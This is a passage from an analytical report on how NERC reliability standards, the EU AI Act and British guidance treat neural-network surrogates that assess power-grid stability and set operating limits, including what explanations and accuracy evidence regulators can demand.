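- the type of limitation, such as voltage collapse.

This is the closest these two standards come to requiring an explanation, and the explanation is about the grid. A planner might learn that a limit prevents voltage collapse if a particular line is lost when demand is high and two local generators are off, but the coordinator does not have to describe how the limit was calculated.

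Canadian provinces adopt the standards on their own schedules. Alberta still uses an older version of FAC-011. Version 4 takes effect there in January 2028, according to AESO's *FAC-011 System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*.

### Planning and real-time operation

The planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to document the criteria or methodology they use to identify instability in their studies of the future grid. FAC-014 requires their stability criteria to be at least as strict as those the reliability coordinator uses for operations, unless the planners supply "a technical rationale" for less strict ones. The standards rarely require a company to give reasons, and this rationale has to justify only the criteria, not the model that applies them.

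NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001-6, requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least every 30 minutes. If the assessment shows that the grid has exceeded an operating limit, the operator must start its plan for correcting the problem. The operator must use its reliability coordinator's methodology to determine whether a limit has been exceeded. IRO-008-3 places a matching duty on reliability coordinators.

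Dated computer logs are enough to prove that the assessments took place. The logs show only when the program ran, so a surrogate model that missed every unstable state could still produce a complete set of them.

Another standard, IRO-018-1(i), partly fills that gap. The version that NERC (2016) filed with FERC requires coordinators to have criteria for evaluating the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments, and to indicate that quality. TOP-010-1(i) sets the same requirements for transmission operators. Engineers wrote these requirements with conventional software in mind, such as a load-flow program that fails to find a solution. A surrogate could meet them by flagging grid states unlike its training data, which would help an operator more than an attribution would. But each company chooses its own criteria, and the requirements don't mention missed alarms.

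### Checking simulators against real events

MOD-033 requires planning coordinators to compare their grid models with the grid's actual behaviour. The requirement goes back to FERC Order No. 693. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), FERC wanted companies to simulate actual events and modify any model that was not accurate enough. MOD-033-3 will replace MOD-033-2, NERC's *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation*. It requires two comparisons at least once every 24 calendar months, one of steady power flows and one of a local dynamic event, and adds a requirement that system models include inverter-based generation.

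These comparisons test the simulator, not a surrogate trained on its results. FERC's order defines model validation as comparing simulation results with measurements, but there are no measurements of a collapse that operators prevented. A simulator could reproduce two years of minor faults well and still misplace the nose of the power-voltage curve, because the grid never operated near that point.

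The order also defines model verification as checking that a model's structure and parameters represent the design and settings of the equipment. It approves a companion standard, MOD-026-2, that applies this check to models of generators and other equipment. A neural network that imitates a generator, like the ones Ellinas and colleagues tested, might have trouble passing because no document lists the right values for its weights, whereas an engineer can compare a controller's gain with the manufacturer's documents. Verification thus favours readable models of equipment, but it does not apply to a surrogate that predicts whether the whole grid is stable.

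Some of the models used in simulators will remain approximate. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, objected to an exemption in MOD-026-2 for existing plants whose manufacturers no longer support a detailed electromagnetic transient (EMT) model. They argued that planners needed such models to accurately assess grids with many inverters. NERC replied that planners could use generic models instead, and that to build detailed ones, owners would have to run tests that stress their plants and could endanger reliability. FERC sided with NERC. A surrogate trained on simulations that use generic models would learn any errors in those models.

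### A voltage limit set by a neural network

Suppose a utility imports power over two lines and wants a neural network to set the import limit. The limit must prevent voltage collapse if one line trips. The network reads 40 measurements and updates its estimate every five minutes, and at present it puts the highest safe import at 900 MW. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

| Requirement | What an auditor can ask to see | What the text leaves open |
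|---|---|---|
| Documented methodology (FAC-011) | A dated description of how limits are determined | How much to say about the network itself |
| Criteria and margins (FAC-011) | The voltage-stability criterion and any margin | The size of the margin and the acceptable rate of missed alarms |
| Contingencies (FAC-011) | A list that includes the loss of either line | How accurate the network must be for each one |
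| Equipment out of service (FAC-011) | A method that considers it | What to do about a configuration absent from training |
| Facts about the limit (FAC-014) | Value, critical facilities, contingency, conditions and type | How to identify the critical facilities |
| Real-time assessment (TOP-001) | Logs of an assessment at least every 30 minutes | How often the assessments may be wrong |
| Comparison with events (MOD-033) | Tests of the planning simulator | Any test of the network |

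The utility cannot decide alone to determine limits with a neural network, because it has to follow its coordinator's methodology. If that methodology prescribes load-flow studies, the coordinator must first revise it and send the new version to neighbouring coordinators, planners and transmission operators. The revision would have to describe how the neural network determines limits. A reasonable description would cover the simulations, inputs, training and tests. The standard does not define an adequate description, so it is uncertain whether an auditor would accept "a neural network trained on load-flow studies".

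The margin must be stated, but it can be any size, even zero. If the network's test errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 MW, the Australian offset of 1.65 standard deviations would reduce the limit from 900 to 867 MW. The methodology must still require the grid to remain stable after each listed contingency, so a limit that is too high fails the standard's purpose. An auditor would need simulations to discover that the limit was too high.

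The ban on relying on load shedding affects the training data. Suppose the training simulations include relays that disconnect customers when the voltage drops. The simulated grid might survive an import of 940 MW only because those relays cut off 60 MW of demand. The network would then learn that 940 MW is safe, and the resulting limit would violate the ban. SHAP values would not reveal the error, because the relays affect the training labels and are not among the network's inputs. An auditor could find it by reading the simulation settings.

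Identifying the critical facilities is harder than with a limit equation, which has a short list of named terms. The utility could rank the 40 inputs by their SHAP values, but the ranking would change with the baseline. It would also describe the model, while planners need to know which equipment determines the limit on the grid. The utility could find this directly by simulation, taking each of 60 nearby facilities out of service in turn and searching again for the highest safe import. At six load-flow runs per search, this takes 360 runs, which is little work for a yearly report.

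Once the network's output becomes the official limit, operators have less freedom to question it. TOP-001 requires them to start their plan whenever the system exceeds a limit, even if the explanation on the screen looks wrong. The utility could probably make a quick simulation the first step of that plan. If the utility also keeps its old 850 MW limit in force, operators must follow the lower of the two. The network could then lower the limit but not raise it above 850 MW, so the utility would gain some protection but no extra capacity.

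The network also counts as one of the utility's assessment tools. Control-room staff must have the authority to approve planned outages of these tools, including outages to install a retrained network. If the network fails unexpectedly for 30 minutes or more, the utility must notify its coordinator.

FAC-011 and FAC-014 require companies to keep evidence for the current year and the previous 12 calendar months, but do not explicitly require them to keep old versions of a model. If the utility retrains the network every month and overwrites the weights, it could prove that the limit was 867 MW on a given day but could not recalculate it.

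The utility would never have to show why the network produced 900 MW rather than 950 MW. An auditor may ask for other evidence that the limit follows the methodology, and a careful utility might include an explanation of the model in that evidence.

### Federal guidance on AI

Federal bodies have published advice on AI in grid operations, but the documents below create no duties for a company that uses a stability surrogate:

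| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's comments to the Department of Energy | April 2024 | Not binding |
| White paper on AI in real-time operations | August 2025 | Not binding |
| Idaho National Laboratory's white paper | September 2025 | Not binding |
| FERC's order on model standards | February 2026 | Binding, but on the accuracy of grid models |

NERC wrote its comments in response to an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It supports the industry's use of AI and gives a preliminary list of applications, including stability and voltage control, compiled from public sources that include some AI-generated text. It suggests that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. It also considers using AI to review compliance evidence, with staff checking any flagged violations. NERC does not discuss whether operators or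 auditors would need explanations.

In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, written at Idaho National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expected standards to fall behind adoption. They propose matching controls to the consequences of an error instead. For example, a good deal of automation is acceptable in a customer's energy report, but an autonomous protection system may need a conventional fallback and manual control. They also call for redundancy and transparency.

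By this reasoning, a surrogate used only to choose which cases to simulate first needs fewer controls than one used to set an operating limit. The NERC standards make a similar distinction without mentioning AI. Their requirements apply to limits and assessments, so a company can use any software for work that affects neither.

### Should NERC require explanations?

FERC's 2026 order describes reliability standards as "objective-based", meaning companies can choose how to comply. This works best when people can observe whether a company has met the objective. A voltage limit that is 50 MW too high does no visible harm until the contingency occurs while imports are high. If the contingency is a line trip that happens once in ten years, and imports are in the dangerous range 2% of the time, the error would be exposed about once in 500 years, assuming the two are independent. Supporters of an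 explainability rule can argue that NERC should not wait for such evidence when engineers could examine the model beforehand.

A rule could also help small utilities. Stewart and colleagues observe that these companies tend to buy tools instead of building them, and often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to change a product. If every utility had to obtain an explanation, suppliers would have to provide one or lose the market. The Idaho researchers are also concerned that as AI takes on decisions too complex for people to process, people may stop understanding the grid the AI depends on. A duty to explain limits could slow that loss of understanding, but only if it required explaining the grid.

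The main difficulty is writing a rule that a bad model would fail. If NERC required SHAP values, any model could comply, however inaccurate. If it required a readable model, it would allow the small decision tree that missed 40 of 300 unstable states and exclude a more accurate neural network. A rule requiring faithful explanations would need a test that auditors could apply consistently, and researchers have not agreed on one.

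Another objection is that new standards are slow to take effect. NERC's board adopted FAC-011-4 in May 2021, and it took effect almost three years later. A rule that named today's explanation methods could be out of date before anyone had to follow it. A coordinator can change its own methodology much faster.

Cost is a weaker objection. FERC puts the cost of compliance work at $63.52 an hour and counts 170 transmission operators. If each spent 200 hours a year on explanations, the total would be about $2.2 million, which is small compared with the damage from a large blackout.

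NERC could require companies to simulate a random sample of a surrogate's "secure" verdicts and report the missed alarms, much as MOD-033 requires regular comparisons between simulators and real events. This would reveal errors before a contingency occurs and leave the choice of method open, since the same test applies to a limit equation, a decision tree or a neural network. If 3,000 sampled verdicts contained no missed alarms, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%. At a minute per simulation, the test would take 50 hours on one processor core, or half an hour on a hundred. It would not detect errors in the simulator, and a company would have to repeat it whenever the model or the grid changed substantially.

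## What European and British rules require

The North American standards on operating limits do not mention machine learning, but the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires that users of a "high-risk" AI system be able to interpret its output. A grid company therefore has to determine whether its stability tool is high-risk. For a model that only advises operators, the official guidance supports either answer.

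### Safety components of the electricity supply

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity, water, gas and heating supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. A tool that helps to run the grid is high-risk under this point only if it is a safety component.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of that term in July 2026, on the grounds that the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if either

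- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or
- its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The provider, the company that supplies the system, determines its intended purpose. A grid company that builds a surrogate for its own control room is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses a system. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the test of what happens when a system fails can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

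*Recital 55* of the Act narrows the term "safety component" for infrastructure to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a fire alarm in a data centre.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is narrower still. It covers only systems that perform one of six protective functions, such as detecting dangerous situations, preventing harm or limiting its consequences. Systems that merely inform, support or optimise do not count. For example, the Commission excludes a forecast of grid imbalances because its link to any harm is indirect, while conceding that errors in the forecast could affect grid stability. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes components whose failure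 is dangerous.

The draft also requires the user to be a company that its government has officially identified as a critical entity. Governments can give transmission operators this status. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same system is outside this category when a company without that status uses it.

A provider might argue that a surrogate is not an AI system under the Act. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some machine-learning models that speed up established physics simulations, such as models that approximate cloud processes in weather forecasts. A surrogate that imitates a time-domain simulation does something similar. However, it also produces a stability assessment that an operator may act on, so the argument is far from certain to succeed.

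### Three stability tools

The table applies these tests to three uses of a surrogate, assuming that it is an AI system and that its user is a critical entity:

| Tool | For high-risk status | Against | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline planning model | Its limits may later help to protect the grid | It only informs engineers, who run their own studies | Not high-risk |
| Advisory stability screen | It monitors grid stability, and nobody may check its "secure" verdicts | It only warns, and the operator decides | Disputed |
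| Model that triggers load shedding | It acts by itself to stop a collapse | Ordinary frequency relays may remain as a backup | Probably high-risk |

The planning model is the easiest to classify, because engineers use it to decide which situations to study. Its classification could change if it sent the limits it produces directly to another AI tool in the control room, since the Commission's draft assesses linked AI systems as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision.

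The advisory screen is much harder to classify. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, including grid stability. But the Commission excludes a system that predicts an outage and warns the control centre so it can switch loads to prevent it. It also excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. A surrogate that predicts instability and alerts the operator resembles all three examples.

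The Commission's reasoning about the outage warning considers only false alarms. It points out that wrongly predicting an outage does not cause one, but a missed alarm can end in a blackout. The Commission also relies on the fact that the system does not act by itself, although the same draft states that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III.

The draft is also inconsistent about AI systems that infrastructure can operate without. It treats a detector of heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component and notes that the bridges can operate without it, which Recital 55 requires of a safety component. But it excludes a tool for optimising traffic flow partly because traffic systems can function without the tool.

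Another factor in the draft, whether a backup is available, gives a more sensible result for stability screens. A company that simulates every contingency and uses the surrogate only for early warning will catch most of the surrogate's missed alarms in simulation. If it simulates only the cases that the surrogate flags, nothing checks the cases classified as secure. The same model should therefore be more likely to count as high-risk the more the company relies on it.

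Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that perform only a preparatory task. The provider of a screening tool could argue that the tool only selects cases for simulation. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the grid does more than prepare a decision. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before supplying the system.

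A model that disconnects customers to stop a frequency collapse takes the protective action itself. A long blackout can endanger life and health on a large scale, which is the danger Recital 55 addresses, although the provider could argue that a blackout is a loss of service rather than physical harm. The provider could also point to ordinary frequency relays that would act if the model did not, but a relay cannot prevent the model from disconnecting customers unnecessarily.

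### What operators must be able to understand

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things,

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy found in testing, with the metrics used, and any known circumstances that affect it
- foreseeable uses that could create risks
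- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

The words "where applicable" suggest that a system need not be able to explain its output. An opaque neural network could therefore probably comply without SHAP values or any other explanation of the model. An operator can interpret "secure" without knowing how the model computed it, but needs to know which contingencies the result covers, which grid configurations the training data included and how often the model misses an unstable state.

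The Act does not specify an accuracy metric. Arowolo and colleagues' multi-label classifier was 99% accurate on one contingency but missed about 116 of 120 unstable states. A provider could truthfully report only the 99% figure. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which this classifier would surely fail to meet. However, a grid company would discover the problem only if the provider also reported the share of unstable states the classifier missed, or if the company ran its own tests.

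Article 14 deals with human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of any interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Attribution methods could count as interpretation tools, but the Article does not require providers to build such tools, and it does not require evidence that they improve decisions. The small trials with grid operators provide no such evidence.

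Some of these abilities are impractical to use during an emergency. On a British grid with 102 GW·s of stored energy, the loss of 1 GW would lower the frequency from 49.2 to 48.8 Hz in about 1.6 seconds if nothing else responded. No operator could review a decision to shed load in that time. Oversight would have to come earlier, when engineers set the conditions under which the model may act and operators decide whether to leave it switched on. The Act permits this because oversight measures may vary with the system's autonomy and context of use.

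The provider of a grid tool normally assesses the tool's compliance itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by an outside body. Authorities can inspect the documentation afterwards, but they may not challenge a provider for omitting the missed-alarm rate until the tool is in use.

### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The person must believe that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

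Article 86 of the EU AI Act excludes critical infrastructure, and the 2026 amendments did not change this. If a high-risk model cuts off power to a district, residents have no right under it to learn why. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts critical infrastructure from the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must carry out.

The European Commission's introductory page *AI Act* gives a reason for regulating opaque systems that helps make sense of the exclusion. If nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it may be hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly, for example in a job application or a claim for public benefits. Decisions about grid stability rarely single out individuals. Detailed explanations could also show attackers which equipment to target.

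For the grid, the Act therefore gives information to the companies that use a system and the people who oversee it, but not to the customers affected by its errors. This fits a product-safety law, in which instructions help users operate a product safely. But when a company has to choose which districts to disconnect, residents could reasonably ask whether the model repeatedly selects the same neighbourhoods, and they would need another legal basis for the question.

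Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can also order companies under its direct supervision to explain their AI systems. It mainly supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. This might include a control-room assistant from a language-model company, but not a surrogate that a grid company has trained on simulations.

### Dates, guidelines and missing standards

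The requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Once a provider has lawfully supplied one unit, later units of the same design are also exempt.

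A company could therefore put a stability screen into service in November 2027 and avoid Articles 13 and 14 as long as the design stays the same. But a surrogate becomes less accurate as the grid changes, so the company would have to retrain it. The recital that explains the exemption does not mention retraining. Changing only the network's weights might not count as a significant change of design, but that would be harder to argue if the company also added new inputs or changed the alarm threshold.

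The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the date of the amending regulation. The consultation closed on 23 July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably follow it, so the contradictory electricity examples matter.

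Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest.

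Two of the drafts cover matters that would affect a stability screen. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* covers logging and went out for comment in May 2026. Another part of the same series was titled "Transparency and human oversight" in March, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the Serbian standards institute. By August, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed it as "Human oversight". Providers therefore have no finished standard for the transparency that Article 13 requires.

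The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency concerning the organisations writing the standards. Openness matters because these organisations' committees will largely decide what "sufficiently transparent" means. A committee without grid engineers might well require a list of influential inputs and overlook the missed-alarm rate.

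### The duty to assess stability

European transmission operators had to assess stability before the AI Act. The System Operation Guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, is binding despite its name. Article 38 requires each operator to assess dynamic stability at least once a year to identify its stability limits and possible stability problems.

How much more the operator must do depends on whether the grid reaches its stability limits before its steady-state limits, such as the maximum current a line can carry without overheating:

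| Situation, for the listed contingencies | Required assessment |
|---|---|
| The grid reaches steady-state limits first | Offline studies during long-term planning |
| During planned outages, the two limits are close or the grid reaches stability limits first | A day-ahead assessment for as long as those conditions last |
| Before any contingency has occurred, stability limits are already the tighter ones | An assessment in every planning phase, and another as soon as possible after a significant change |

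Suppose a group of lines can carry 900 MW without risk of overheating. If the grid remains stable up to 1,200 MW, offline studies are enough. If a fall in stored energy reduces the stability limit to 850 MW, the operator has to assess stability far more often, and a fast surrogate becomes more attractive.

The Guideline neither mentions machine learning nor requires an explanation of the model. But the yearly assessment does require a modest explanation of the grid, because the operator has to identify limits and problems. A surrogate that outputs only "stable" or "unstable" would therefore not be enough. It would need to search for the limit by varying the transfer, as Australian engineers do with a simulator, and then determine whether the problem is, say, voltage collapse or loss of synchronism.

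Neighbouring operators must also coordinate their methods when one grid could affect the stability of another. An operator that wants to replace simulations with a surrogate may therefore have to convince engineers in another country to accept it. They would probably ask for test results on agreed scenarios and contingencies, which the Guideline already requires for coordinated assessments.

Article 39 requires protection to disconnect faults that could cause widespread instability faster than the critical clearing time calculated in the assessment. Suppose the protection takes 0.10 seconds and the archive program tested on Slovenian data estimates a critical time of 0.14 seconds. The program's average error was about 0.05 seconds, so the true critical time could be below 0.10 seconds. Even if the program clearly displayed the past cases behind its estimate, the operator would still need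 a simulation to be confident that the grid is safe.

These duties apply to the operator whatever tool it uses. If a court decided that advisory screens are not high-risk, Articles 13 and 14 would not apply, but the operator would still have to find its stability limits and act when the grid exceeds them.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. A British company that supplies a high-risk system to a grid operator in the EU must comply with the Act, but the Act does not cover the same system in a British control room. Britain did keep an amended version of the System Operation Guideline in domestic law after leaving the EU.

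The British government's 2023 white paper on AI asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own sectors, including "appropriate transparency and explainability". It describes explainability as the extent to which relevant people can access, interpret and understand a system's decision-making processes. This is closer to an explanation of the model than anything in Article 13, but the appropriate level of explainability depends on the risk. The white paper also suggests that technical standards such as IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, could help regulators, but it does not make them compulsory.

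Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. The guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal obligations for companies. It recommends good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence, in proportion to the risk of each use, but sets no explainability test for stability models. A company could reasonably require less explanation for a model that selects cases for planning studies than for one that sheds load. If either model contributed to a blackout, the company would still be accountable under its licence and existing law.

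Ofgem has more power over a model when a company needs approval for a change based on the model's results. For example, NESO's plan to run the grid with less inertia needed clearer evidence that its simulations matched reality. If NESO based a similar proposal on a surrogate, Ofgem could ask for the same kind of evidence, including simulations of cases the surrogate had classified as secure.
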